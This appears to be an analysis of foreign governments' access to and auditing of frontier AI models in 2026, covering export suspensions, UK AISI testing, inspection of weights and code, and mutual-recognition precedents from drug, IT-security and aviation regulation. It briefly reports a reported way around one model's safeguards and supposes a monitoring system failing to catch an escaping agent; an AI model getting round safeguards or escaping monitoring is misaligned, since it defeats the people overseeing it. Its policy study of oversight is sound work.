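Governments were already asking for access to American models in the spring of 2026, when the United States had no mandatory audits. In April, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so that selected organisations could repair their systems first. The 12 technology companies in the inner circle for this release were all American, according to Antena 3's *Mythos, AI-ul capabil de atacuri cibernetice la scară largă, rămâne inaccesibil*, citing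 Politico. UK AISI had already tested the model, but Germany's cybersecurity agency had only talked to Anthropic about it.

Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions to have access to Mythos, partly to keep competition fair, according to Antena 3's *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos*. In May, EU finance ministers pressed for European businesses to get the model. They feared that hackers with a similar tool could attack the financial system, as Reporter.gr's *ΕΕ* reports, citing Bloomberg.

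Most of these officials wanted to use Mythos for defence rather than inspect it as regulators. In practice the two are hard to separate, because anyone who can run Mythos long enough to find flaws in a bank's software can also evaluate the model's hacking ability.

Anthropic told the European Commission that it needed American government permission to share Mythos, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*, so EU officials also raised the matter with Washington. Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos* adds that the negotiations covered how much of European systems Anthropic might see while Europeans used the model. A government that asks for access may therefore have to reveal some confidential information in return.

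*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was among those that lost access when the American government restricted Anthropic's models in June. Some early testers, including Dragos and Cisco, kept a preview version. By 10 September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and had also received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026). The EU got this access after about five months of asking, even though it had no comparable model to offer in return.

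### The 18-day suspension

The June restriction affected far more people than just European officials. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere. The models share an underlying system, but Anthropic designed Fable for the public and removed some safeguards for Mythos.

The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying, presumably because it could not quickly check each user's nationality.

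The government had apparently learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon researchers reportedly found it, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. It also complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Outsiders can't settle this dispute because the government has not published its technical case.

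Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 companies and institutions, but licensing restrictions remained for everyone else, as ARY News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reports. The same day, OpenAI said it was limiting the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but objected to the government "picking the customers".

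The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, and access began to return the next day, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

The legal basis for the order is unsettled. The government relied on a 2018 export control law and on rules that treat showing technology to a foreigner as an export. Rasser cites a Harvard Law Review analysis that points out that the software never leaves the country when a foreigner uses a model on an American server. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

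Other countries cared more about losing access than about the legal details. India had recently joined a group of about 15 countries with access to Anthropic's Mythos models. After the suspension, Indian officials asked Washington to explain its export policy and to promise not to block advanced systems without warning. They came away with the impression that trusted partners would have stable access, according to Financial Express' *US allows Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for ‘trusted partners’*. That impression doesn't bind the United States as a treaty would, so India would have little recourse if American policy changed.

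Testing before release had not prevented any of this. Anthropic says that the American government, UK AISI and private groups together spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. An audit law would therefore do little to reassure foreign customers if the government could still withdraw an approved model without giving reasons. Rasser proposes an American security review agency with clear emergency powers and a path towards mutual recognition with allies. That would give India and the EU a procedure to follow, although Congress would also have to restrict the use of export controls outside that procedure.

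### Washington's request about UK AISI

Even Britain's access to new models depended on Washington, although British evaluators had seen Mythos months before the EU's. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their newest models until the American government had tested them. An unnamed American official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

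Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, saying that only a set of American organisations had it. But the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute could still test models representing the industry's main advances in capability.

The American argument has some force, because every additional organisation that runs a model like Mythos could learn about flaws in American systems before anyone repairs them. But two 30-day reviews in succession would delay Heron by 60 days, compared with 30 if both governments reviewed it at the same time. If the developer refused to wait for the second review, British evaluators would see the model only after its release.

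On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that UK AISI would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) relays the newspaper's report that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, while Narayan said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped bring ministers and technology executives together. Neither explanation involves a British threat to retaliate. The case looks more like Keohane's diffuse reciprocity, in which a long record of cooperation earns some goodwill, although private negotiations may have included a more specific exchange.

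Narayan was confident about testing the latest models but did not promise that the arrangement would last. He told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### China's review and American limits on Chinese models

China began pre-release reviews of AI services long before the American proposals of 2026. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people. A Chinese committee's 2024 technical standard called for developers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and required acceptable answers to at least 90% of those sampled. Many of the risks it lists are political, such as content that promotes the overthrow of the state, and a model could pass such a test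 and still have dangerous hacking abilities.

MacCarthy (2026) argues in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that China could easily adapt this system to restrict models for safety reasons. He writes that China has not approved any American models for use there. American companies also officially exclude Chinese users, but many Chinese researchers reach the models through servers abroad.

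Chinese authorities had quietly tolerated this, but more recently they told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that they said allowed American surveillance. MacCarthy also reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users, partly because its leaders fear the United States could use them to attack Chinese networks.

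The United States has its own restrictions. The Defense Department and other agencies ban Chinese models from government systems, two House committees are investigating the security risks, and the State Department has told embassies to publicise the dangers. Extending these bans to private companies would be expensive. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. Airbnb reportedly uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service.

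Each government can cite the other's restrictions to justify its own, but that does not prove that either is retaliating. China's review began as a way to control speech at home, and both countries have security fears that would exist without any dispute over audits. China could respond to an American audit law by refusing to approve Heron, but because of existing barriers, Heron's developer probably had no official Chinese sales to lose. China could still retaliate in other areas, such as trade in goods.

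MacCarthy proposes testing American and Chinese models against the same standards for cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of human control. The United States could enforce this for open models by requiring sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to host only certified models. He suggests using the US–China dialogue on AI to begin exchanging information. A common standard would be easier to defend than a ban based on nationality, but Chinese developers would have to trust American testers, or the United States would have to trust Chinese ones.

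### What foreign inspectors could reach

"Access to a model" can mean anything from a list of answers to the complete system. Providing the complete system places a much greater burden on the developer.

| What inspectors get | What they can check | Security cost | Trade-secret cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | How the model answers and acts | They may find flaws in other people's software, or ways around the safeguards | A rival could train its own model on the answers |
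| Internal documents | Past tests, incidents and safety decisions | A leak could reveal weak defences and dangerous abilities | Training methods and product plans |
| Source code | How the company trains, runs and monitors the model | A leak could help attackers break into the company | Engineering work that rivals could copy |
| Weights | The model itself, including what it does with its safeguards off | A thief could run it anywhere, and nobody could recall it | Most of the model's commercial value |

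The disputes over Mythos and UK AISI were mainly about running the models, which gives the tester their outputs. Even this access worried Washington, because a powerful model's outputs can include working attacks on real systems. Constantin reports that the Mythos preview had identified thousands of software vulnerabilities.

Outputs can also reveal commercially valuable skills. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported improving the reasoning of several smaller models by training them on about 800,000 samples produced with its larger R1 model. An inspector who put a million questions to Heron could collect a set of that size. The developer could limit the number of questions and log them, but too strict a limit would prevent a thorough evaluation.

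Documents are easier to control, because the developer can show them in a reading room and black out passages that have nothing to do with safety. But the inspector has to trust those redactions. An inspector who suspected the developer of hiding a failed test might reasonably ask for the original records, which could also describe how the developer trained the model.

Source code is less useful for judging Heron than for judging ordinary software. It shows how the company trained the model and which checks it runs on users' requests, but regulators can't determine Heron's hacking ability by reading it. A regulator might need the code after an incident, for example to find out why the monitoring system failed to detect an escaping agent. The case for demanding all the code before every release is weaker.

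The weights are the most dangerous thing to hand over. Heron has 1 trillion parameters, and if the company stores each one in two bytes, the model would fit on a 2-terabyte portable drive. If ten governments each kept a copy and each had an independent 1% chance of losing it in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be almost 10%.

Inspectors could avoid most of this by running their tests on the company's own computers, and engineers are developing other ways to check a model without handing over its weights.

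### Trade rules on source code

Some trade agreements already limit demands for source code. Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, bars each country from requiring access to source code, or to algorithms expressed in it, as a condition for importing, selling or using software owned by a person from another member.

The article has an exception for regulators and courts. They may require a company to provide code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. If Heron attacked a Canadian hospital, a Canadian regulator could use this exception to demand the relevant code.

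A rule that demanded code before every release would be more open to challenge. The regulator could argue that each audit inspects a specific model. The developer could reply that an exception for specific cases can't cover every product in an industry, because the ban would then have almost no effect.

The CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact whose members include Australia, Japan, Canada and Britain, has a similar ban in Article 14.17. It covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. Governments may require changes to source code so that a product complies with their laws. Unlike the USMCA's ban, the article has no express exception for regulators' inspections, so a member that wanted to inspect a mass-market model's code might have to rely on the pact's broader exceptions for public policy or security.

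These rules would do little to help Heron's developer. The United States has not joined the CPTPP, so an American company cannot rely on it in Australia, and Germany belongs to neither agreement. The USMCA would protect the company only in Canada and Mexico, where it has no plans to sell.

The two bans probably do not cover weights either. Neither article mentions weights, which are produced by training rather than written by programmers as source code is. A government barred from demanding Heron's source code could therefore argue that it was still free to demand the weights, the most valuable part of Heron. New agreements could close this gap by covering weights explicitly and defining when an auditor may examine them.

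American support for source-code rules in trade agreements has varied. In October 2023 the US trade representative withdrew support for them in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying that Congress needed room to regulate large technology companies. A government that plans to inspect foreign models has a similar reason to avoid these rules, but without them it can offer its own developers less protection abroad.

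### Thirty versions and ten states

Even if every foreign inspector were honest and careful, separate audits would be wasteful. If developers released 30 model versions a year and ten states each audited every version separately, the total would be:

30 versions × 10 states = 300 audits a year

One audit per version would mean 30 audits. At 36 audits per team per year, the slowest case in the earlier queue, 300 audits would need at least nine teams, which would have little spare time. If each of the ten states had its own evaluator with the $84 million budget that the Institute for Progress recommends for CAISI, the total cost would be $840 million a year.

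If ten governments each required their own audit, the same few specialist testers would get requests from all of them, and the developer's staff would have to answer ten sets of questions about every version of a model.

The states could work at the same time, so their delays would not simply add up. But if each of ten states had a 95% chance of finishing within 30 days, and their delays were unrelated, the chance of all ten finishing on time would be only about 60%. The real figure might be higher, since a model that is hard for one auditor to assess will probably be hard for others too.

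Some repetition is useful. If one team would miss a dangerous ability half the time, two teams working independently would both miss it only a quarter of the time. But a tenth team that ran much the same hacking tests as the first nine would add little. It would help more by testing something the others had neglected or by checking how the model behaves in the local language.

The figure of ten is also only an example. Smaller countries may rely on another government's audit because they lack evaluators, and others may not regulate frontier models at all. Duplication would be worst among countries that can afford their own institutes, and those countries are also the most likely to have staff who can judge each other's work.

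### Would American audits cause the demands?

Opponents of mandatory audits can argue that the United States would set a bad precedent by requiring them, leading other governments to claim the same right over Heron. Some governments threatened a similar response to cargo scanning. A foreign ministry seeking access to American technology could also cite the American law and present its request as a routine safety measure.

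The record so far suggests that other governments would make demands even if the United States did not require audits. China's review dates from 2023 and the EU's AI Act from 2024, when the United States had no mandatory audits. Australia announced its planned standards after an American model broke into a government portal. European ministers wanted access to Mythos because they thought it could protect or endanger their banks. In each case, the government was responding to what AI could do or say in its own country.

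American actions did affect some demands. India asked for assurances because Washington had just cut off two models without warning. MacCarthy expects the discovery of this "kill switch" to make it hard to persuade other countries to give up Chinese models. TechCentral complains that Hassabis's proposed standards body would give African governments no say in which models reach their markets. Countries in that position have an incentive to set up their own checks or buy from someone else.

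The precedent argument therefore supports choosing the terms of audits carefully, but only weakly supports having no audits. No one yet knows how other states would respond to a mandatory American audit, but they may well copy its details. If American law required foreign developers to hand over their weights, the United States could hardly object when a foreign regulator asked for Heron's. If the United States kept its threshold secret, other governments might do the same, and American companies could not tell whether those governments were applying their thresholds fairly.

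A law that required only supervised testing and relevant safety records from foreign developers would give other governments a less dangerous example to copy. Before voting for any inspection power, members of Congress could ask whether they would accept French officials using the same power in California. But many members would reject even supervised testing by Chinese officials. The law could restrict reciprocal inspections to countries that protect confidential information and let American officials verify that they do.

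## How mutual recognition of inspections works in trade

Under a 2012 law, the FDA may send a foreign regulator a drug factory inspection report containing trade secrets without asking the manufacturer. It must first certify that the foreign government can protect the information and get a written promise that it will. The FDA has certified the governments of all EU countries, according to its *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023). American and European inspectors now use each other's reports to avoid inspecting the same factories twice. This arrangement took about two decades to achieve, and similar plans for other products failed.

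### From sharing reports to accepting foreign rules

Suppose a company in Texas makes a wireless baby monitor and wants to sell it in Germany. Somebody has to test the monitor, inspect the factory or certify the product. Trade lawyers call this work conformity assessment, and Germany could rely on American assessments to varying degrees.

| Arrangement | What happens to the baby monitor | What Germany gives up |
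|---|---|---|
| Sharing reports | American officials send their test results, but Germany tests the monitor anyway | Nothing |
| Reliance | German officials read the American results and decide whether they need more tests | No legal power, though they depend on American work |
| Accepting foreign test results | A Texas laboratory tests the monitor against EU rules, and Germany accepts the certificate | The right to demand a repeat test before sale |
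| Accepting foreign rules | The monitor meets American rules, and Germany admits it even where EU rules differ | The power to apply its own rules to that import |

People call both of the last two arrangements mutual recognition, which causes confusion. The common objection that a country would have to accept a partner's lower standards applies only if it accepts foreign rules. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, a 2016 OECD working paper by Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, found only two examples of countries accepting foreign rules broadly, the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Both depend on unusually deep economic integration and shared political institutions.

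Most mutual recognition agreements cover only test results. The Texas laboratory has to learn and apply the European rules, and the EU does not change its safety requirements. Correia de Brito and colleagues counted more than 130 such agreements, most often for telecommunications equipment, drug manufacturing and electronic goods. Some cover a much wider range, such as the EU's agreement with New Zealand, which also includes machinery, medical devices and pressure equipment, according to the OECD. But governments rarely report how much anyone uses these agreements, so the number signed is weak evidence that they work.

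Customs authorities' recognition of each other's trusted traders is closer to reliance, because they can still inspect any container.

### How an agreement operates

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) between the EU and the United States covers six types of product. To test baby monitors for the European market under the agreement, the Texas laboratory would first have to show that it is competent, usually by getting accredited. An accreditation body examines a laboratory's staff, equipment and methods, often against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories.

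A country could cheat by setting up a lenient accreditation body, so accreditation bodies also check one another. In a peer assessment, experts from other countries visit the accreditation body, read its files and watch its assessors examine a laboratory.

Next, an American authority designates the laboratory as fit to do this work. For telecommunications equipment, the authorities are NIST and the Federal Communications Commission. The United States then proposes the laboratory to the EU, which has 60 days to accept or oppose it. If the EU contests the laboratory's competence with documented evidence, or says in writing that it needs another 30 days to check the evidence, the laboratory stays off the list for the time being. The American authority must keep auditing the laboratory after it joins the list.

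Each side must also normally give the other 60 days' notice before changing a relevant rule, so that the laboratory can adjust its tests. Neither side may publish the other's trade secrets or let a laboratory do so.

If the EU later doubts the laboratory, it must explain why in writing, and the laboratory can reply. A joint committee for the sector then has 10 days to settle the matter, and a higher committee has another 10. Each side has one vote and decisions must be unanimous, so the Americans could block one. But if the higher committee reaches no decision, the EU can have the laboratory suspended anyway. A determined importer can therefore stop accepting a laboratory's work in about 20 days, though it must normally honour certificates the laboratory issued before the suspension.

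Regulators can act even faster against a dangerous product. Under the agreement's safeguard clause, Germany could ban or recall the baby monitor immediately and would then have 15 days to give its reasons. Either side can also end the whole agreement with six months' notice. These clauses make recognition less risky for the importing country, but an exporter can't be sure of keeping its access.

Recognition under the agreement does not extend to a partner's other partners, so the United States would not have to accept tests from Japanese laboratories even if the EU did. Ten countries would need 45 two-party agreements (10 × 9 ÷ 2) to recognise one another, which is one reason to prefer a single agreement among many countries.

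### What WTO rules require

The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* applies to every member of the World Trade Organization. The aim stated in its preamble is to keep product rules and conformity assessment from creating unnecessary obstacles to trade. Under Article 5, a member must treat foreign products no worse than similar domestic ones and test them no more strictly than necessary to be confident that they comply. It must also finish its assessments as quickly as possible and protect confidential information. If a manufacturer changes a product after approval, the member may check only what is necessary to confirm that it still complies.

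Article 6 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to accept foreign test results "whenever possible", provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives the same assurance as their own. This leaves most of the decision with the importing country, which can ask whether foreign laboratories have lasting technical competence. ILAC's *The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* points out that the article names accreditation as a way to show this competence. (ILAC is an international association of accreditation bodies.) The agreement also encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition if another member asks, but does not oblige them to reach a deal.

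The agreement covers goods and excludes services, so it is unclear how far any of this applies to AI models. A household robot with a model inside is a good, while a German customer who sends questions to Heron on a server in California is probably buying a service. Downloaded weights are harder to classify, because WTO members have disagreed since the 1990s about whether software sent over the internet is a good or a service. In 2021 the EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO committee that oversees the agreement, so the EU evidently thought the agreement might cover at least some AI rules.

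A separate WTO agreement on services lets a country recognise licences or certificates that another country has granted to service suppliers, but does not require it to. A country that recognises them must give other interested members a chance to negotiate a similar arrangement. So whether Heron is a good or a service, its developer could not count on WTO law to make Germany accept an American audit. Germany could also argue that Heron's hacking ability raises national security concerns, for which WTO law allows exceptions.

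### The EU–US agreement of 1998

Most of the 1998 agreement did not work as planned.

| Sector | What happened |
|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Still operating |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other) | Still operating |
| Electrical safety | Failed |
| Medical devices | Failed |
| Recreational boats | Inactive since 2006, as of the OECD paper |
| Drug manufacturing | Never fully implemented; a new version took effect in 2017 |

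NIST's *U.S.-EU MRA and the U.S.–EEA EFTA States Mutual Recognition Agreements* describes how American laboratories can still apply under the telecommunications arrangements. But *Transatlantic MRAs* (Pelkmans and Correia de Brito, 2015) estimated that the parts of the U.S.-EU agreement that worked covered only about a fifth of the relevant exports. It also found that the EU had insisted on adding three sectors in which its companies were relatively competitive, to balance the deal, and that these were the sectors where problems arose.

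Under the text, telecommunications testing also could not leave its two-year trial until the two sides had accepted a representative number of electrical safety bodies. Negotiators link sectors this way to stop a partner from taking only the parts it likes, but a dispute in one sector can then delay another.

In electrical safety, the European and American systems differed too much for mutual recognition. European manufacturers can declare many machines safe themselves, while the American workplace safety regulator, OSHA, requires an approved laboratory to certify certain equipment before employers may use it. In 2010, OSHA refused an EU request to accept manufacturers' declarations, according to a presentation for the European Parliament. Orgalim (2023), which represents European technology manufacturers, called for a new agreement and reported that OSHA still required laboratory marks for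 37 product categories. Under its proposal, European laboratories would certify machinery against American rules, so OSHA would not have to accept self-declaration.

Exporters also needed the agreement less than its negotiators expected. Pelkmans and Correia de Brito found that companies could often get their products certified through cheaper, faster private arrangements that used equally qualified laboratories.

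In Europe, private companies called notified bodies certify the riskier medical devices, while in the United States the FDA makes the decision itself. TACD, a group of American and European consumer organisations, called the medical device plan unacceptable in its *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) because it moved public duties to private bodies abroad. TACD also feared that tying two regulators together would make it harder for either to raise its standards. That fear had little legal basis, because the agreement expressly let each side choose its own level of protection, but a regulator might still hesitate to make a change that would upset its partner.

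*Addressing the Regulatory Divergences in the Medical Devices Sector*, a paper from ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, later described the attempts to bridge the two systems as basically fruitless. Companies still had to repeat some clinical tests for devices that another country had already authorised.

### Why drug-factory inspections took two decades

The original drug agreement gave the United States and the EU three years to decide whether their inspection systems were equivalent. *TTIP as a platform for progress in pharma and medtech regulations* (2016), by the international law firm Covington, says the attempt failed at this confidence-building stage. Inspectors had to compare a large American agency with one or more separate authorities in every EU country.

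Trade secret law was another obstacle until Congress changed it in 2012. Inspection reports are full of details about how a factory makes its products, and a regulator that received a heavily redacted report would have had to trust the conclusion without seeing much of the evidence.

The second attempt began with the regulators examining each other's work. From 2014, FDA staff went to Europe, watched EU auditors assess national inspectorates against 78 indicators, and accompanied inspectors on factory visits. The FDA then reviewed each authority itself, including its rules on conflicts of interest, its inspectors' training records and samples of its reports. It judged whether the authority was "capable", meaning, for example, that it had trained inspectors, enough resources and the power to act on their findings. The authority's procedures did not have to be identical to the FDA's.

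The new arrangement took effect in November 2017, when the FDA had approved the first few countries. In July 2019, the FDA finished assessing all 28 countries then in the EU. The assessments took about five years, even though the authorities worked under the same EU law. The FDA has since added most of the authorities that inspect veterinary drugs and made agreements with Britain and Switzerland, according to its *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*.

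By December 2019 the FDA had put off 157 inspections in the EU after reading its partners' reports (Abdoo, 2019, *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex*). The FDA estimated that it did 25% fewer routine inspections in the EU that year, according to *MRA*, a trade-press article. The agreement also helped when COVID-19 stopped most FDA inspections in March 2020. According to the GAO, the agency used reports from trusted foreign regulators as one substitute.

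More recent figures differ widely. The FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* counts 392 routine foreign inspections that the agency recognised in fiscal 2025, 368 for the EU and 24 for Britain. But the FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* counts 61 inspections by its partners in the same year, and The FDA Group, a consultancy, gives 198 for the year before. The first report covers animal drugs and more biological products, which may explain part of the gap. Neither FDA figure alone is enough to conclude that recognition is growing or shrinking.

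All these numbers measure inspectors' visits and provide little evidence of whether medicines became safer. The FDA asked the US National Academies to study recognition agreements around the world, and Abdoo reports that the Academies found surprisingly little data on how well such agreements work.

The FDA has also kept a lot of control. It can inspect any European factory at any time, and in fiscal 2025 it inspected 227 drug and device establishments in the EU. The agreement excludes devices, as well as human blood, plasma and tissue. Another trade-press article, *Despite MRA*, points to a clause that lets either side refuse a partner's inspection document in specific circumstances. Even when both sides agree on the facts, they can impose different penalties.

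The agreement mainly covers routine inspections of factories already in business. Before approving a new drug, the FDA may also inspect the factory to confirm that it can make the drug and that the data in the application are genuine. These inspections are more like a pre-deployment audit than routine ones are. The FDA intends to share them too, but only once it and its partners thoroughly understand each other's programmes. In fiscal 2025, the FDA itself still did 15 application-related inspections in the EU.

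### Common Criteria and the limit on IT security certificates

Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise certificates issued under it, and about 30 countries now take part. Some can issue certificates, while others only accept them.

If a laboratory in France tests a firewall and the French cybersecurity agency certifies it, a Japanese ministry can accept the certificate without ordering the tests again. Before a country can issue certificates, experts from other countries in the arrangement watch it handle real evaluations, and they return periodically to check on it. Each certificate applies to a particular version of the product. The maker can have the certificate extended to cover a minor update, but a major change requires a new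 evaluation.

The standard has seven assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL2, evaluators study the product's basic design, run tests and look for weaknesses that an attacker with modest skills could exploit. At EAL4, they also examine source code. At the highest levels, they consider very skilled attackers, and the developer must describe parts of the design mathematically. A higher level means evaluators examined the product more thoroughly, but a product at EAL2 may still be secure.

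Members originally recognised certificates up to EAL4. In 2014 they lowered the limit to EAL2, except for products that follow a "collaborative protection profile", whose certificates can still be recognised up to EAL4. Experts from several countries write each profile, which sets out security requirements and tests for one type of product.

Members wanted results that different laboratories could reproduce, which is harder at higher levels. Two competent teams following the same checklist will probably agree about whether a firewall's manual is complete, but they may well disagree about whether a skilled attacker could get through, because the answer depends on how inventive the testers are. Governments also use highly rated products to protect their own secrets, and may not want to depend on a foreign laboratory or show it the full design. The arrangement therefore lets a member refuse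 recognition on national security grounds.

A smaller group of European countries went further under an agreement called SOG-IS, recognising certificates for smart cards and some similar devices up to EAL7. Their specialists had worked together for years on one narrow kind of product and had agreed on which attacks to try and how to rate them. So the limit on recognition depends partly on the testers, and it can rise if they develop common methods.

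### One audit for five medical device regulators

The FDA rejected much of what the 1998 agreement offered on medical devices, but it later joined the Medical Device Single Audit Program, which relies on private auditors. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States run the program, which began as a pilot in 2014 and became fully operational in 2017.

Suppose a company in Ohio makes insulin pumps and sells them in all five countries. It hires an auditing organisation that the five regulators have jointly approved. The auditor visits the factory and checks how the company designs its pumps, controls its suppliers and handles complaints. Most of the questions come from ISO 13485, an international standard for companies that make medical devices. The auditor adds questions on each country's own rules wherever the company sells, so the countries don't need identical laws. The auditor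 returns every year and does a full audit every third year.

The auditor grades each problem from 1 to 5 and must warn the regulators within five working days if it finds something very serious. The regulators can all use the same report, but they use it differently. Since 2019, Canada has required a certificate from the programme for all but the lowest-risk devices. The FDA accepts the report in place of a routine inspection, though it can still send its own staff to investigate a suspected problem. Brazil can use the report instead of inspecting the factory before it approves a high-risk device. Any of the five regulators could refuse to let the pump onto its market even if the other four had accepted it.

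This is reliance rather than full mutual recognition, which is probably why the FDA could accept it. The regulators choose the auditors, observe their work and can remove them. Some of these auditors, including BSI and TÜV SÜD, are also notified bodies in Europe, so the FDA was not opposed to private auditors as such. Because the manufacturer still pays the auditor, the regulators' supervision is important.

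The EU observes the programme but is not a full member. Emergo by UL (2025), a consultancy for device makers, reported that existing audit templates could meet some EU requirements, but that the European Commission had not yet acknowledged them. Acknowledging them would spare companies and notified bodies some duplicate paperwork.

The audit covers the company's procedures, and regulators judge the safety of each device separately.

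### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have relied on each other for decades. The country where a company designs an aircraft certifies it, and other countries then decide how much of that work to repeat. Under an agreement in force since 2011, the EU's aviation agency, EASA, concentrated on new or unusual features of American aircraft and accepted many other findings from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

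The FAA also delegated much of its work. It authorised Boeing employees to check on its behalf whether parts of a design met the rules. This gave the agency access to more engineers than it could hire, but Boeing paid their salaries. When EASA accepted an FAA finding, it might therefore have been accepting the judgement of a Boeing employee.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA approved it later that month. The aircraft's new flight-control software, MCAS, could push its nose down based on a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS before two crashes that killed 346 people, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019.

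The FAA then invited experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review the certification. They concluded in an October 2019 report that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing's documents did not describe the system as a whole, so officials who read one part could miss how it affected another. The experts also found signs that Boeing put undue pressure on employees who were doing the FAA's work.

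Other regulators stopped waiting for the FAA and grounded the Boeing 737 MAX first. China did so on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, EASA on 12 March, and the FAA on 13 March. EASA also told the FAA that it would not delegate any part of the decision on Boeing's changes, and that it would review other critical systems as well as MCAS. It carried out its own test flights in September 2020.

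The FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, but EASA waited another ten weeks. EASA also set some different conditions, such as letting pilots switch off a distracting false alarm that the FAA wanted left on. China did not clear the aircraft until December 2021.

The aviation agreement survived, and EASA continued to accept much of the FAA's work, but EASA's director, Patrick Ky, said it would examine American projects more closely. In December 2020 the US Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. Because of the loss of trust, Boeing faced more reviews of later aircraft and was less certain when it could sell them abroad.

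### When recognition lasted

The EU and the United States were close allies in 1998, but that was not enough to make mutual recognition work in most of the sectors they chose. Pelkmans and Correia de Brito conclude that domestic regulators must be satisfied, both during and after negotiations, that a deal won't weaken their protection of the public. The first version of the drug agreement mostly gave FDA inspectors a deadline, but the agreement succeeded later, after they had spent years observing their European counterparts.

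Similar rules helped but were not essential. Telecommunications companies already had strong reasons to use common standards, because their equipment has to work together. The medical device programme dealt with differences by adding questions for each country. Differences in electrical safety would have been much harder to resolve, since one side required a laboratory's certificate and the other often did not.

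Recognition was also easier when the receiving regulator could see the evidence and reject the conclusion. Allowing rejection makes recognition less valuable to companies, since they can't be certain that passing one inspection will get them into every market. But a regulator that would have to accept foreign results it disagrees with has good reason to refuse the agreement.

Whether regulators accept each other's inspections seems to have depended less on the stakes than on the kind of judgement involved. Regulators share inspections of drug factories, even though a badly made drug can kill people, because trained inspectors can look at the same records and equipment. Recognition of IT security certificates is narrower at the levels where the result depends most on a tester's ingenuity.

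Regulators also have to keep checking whether they can rely on their partners. EASA had good reasons to rely on the FAA when their agreement began, but it did not see clearly enough how much of the 737 MAX certification work the FAA had left to Boeing. The drug agreement requires continuing checks that each approved authority still meets the FDA's requirements. Such checks should cover who carried out the inspections, because a regulator that was competent when its partner assessed it may since have delegated the work.

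## Making AI audit results acceptable in another country

If an American auditor tests an AI model and sends the Australian regulator only a one-page certificate of approval, the regulator can't do much with it. The regulator would not know whether the auditor had tested the version that Australians will use, how hard the auditor had tried to make the model misbehave, or who had paid for the work. Drug regulators began to use each other's factory inspections only once they could read the full reports, and AI regulators will want at least that much detail.

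### What the audit report must contain

*The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) proposes a standard summary that would let a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra judge a foreign evaluation without repeating it. The summary would cover the model version, the evaluators' credentials and access, how they drew out the model's full abilities, the statistics, the hazards they tested for and the known limitations. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes that auditors list what they left out and why, for example because the developer refused access.

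An invented report on Heron might contain these entries.

| Item | Entry for Heron | What Australia could judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Heron 1.0, with a digital fingerprint of its weights | Whether an update needs new tests |
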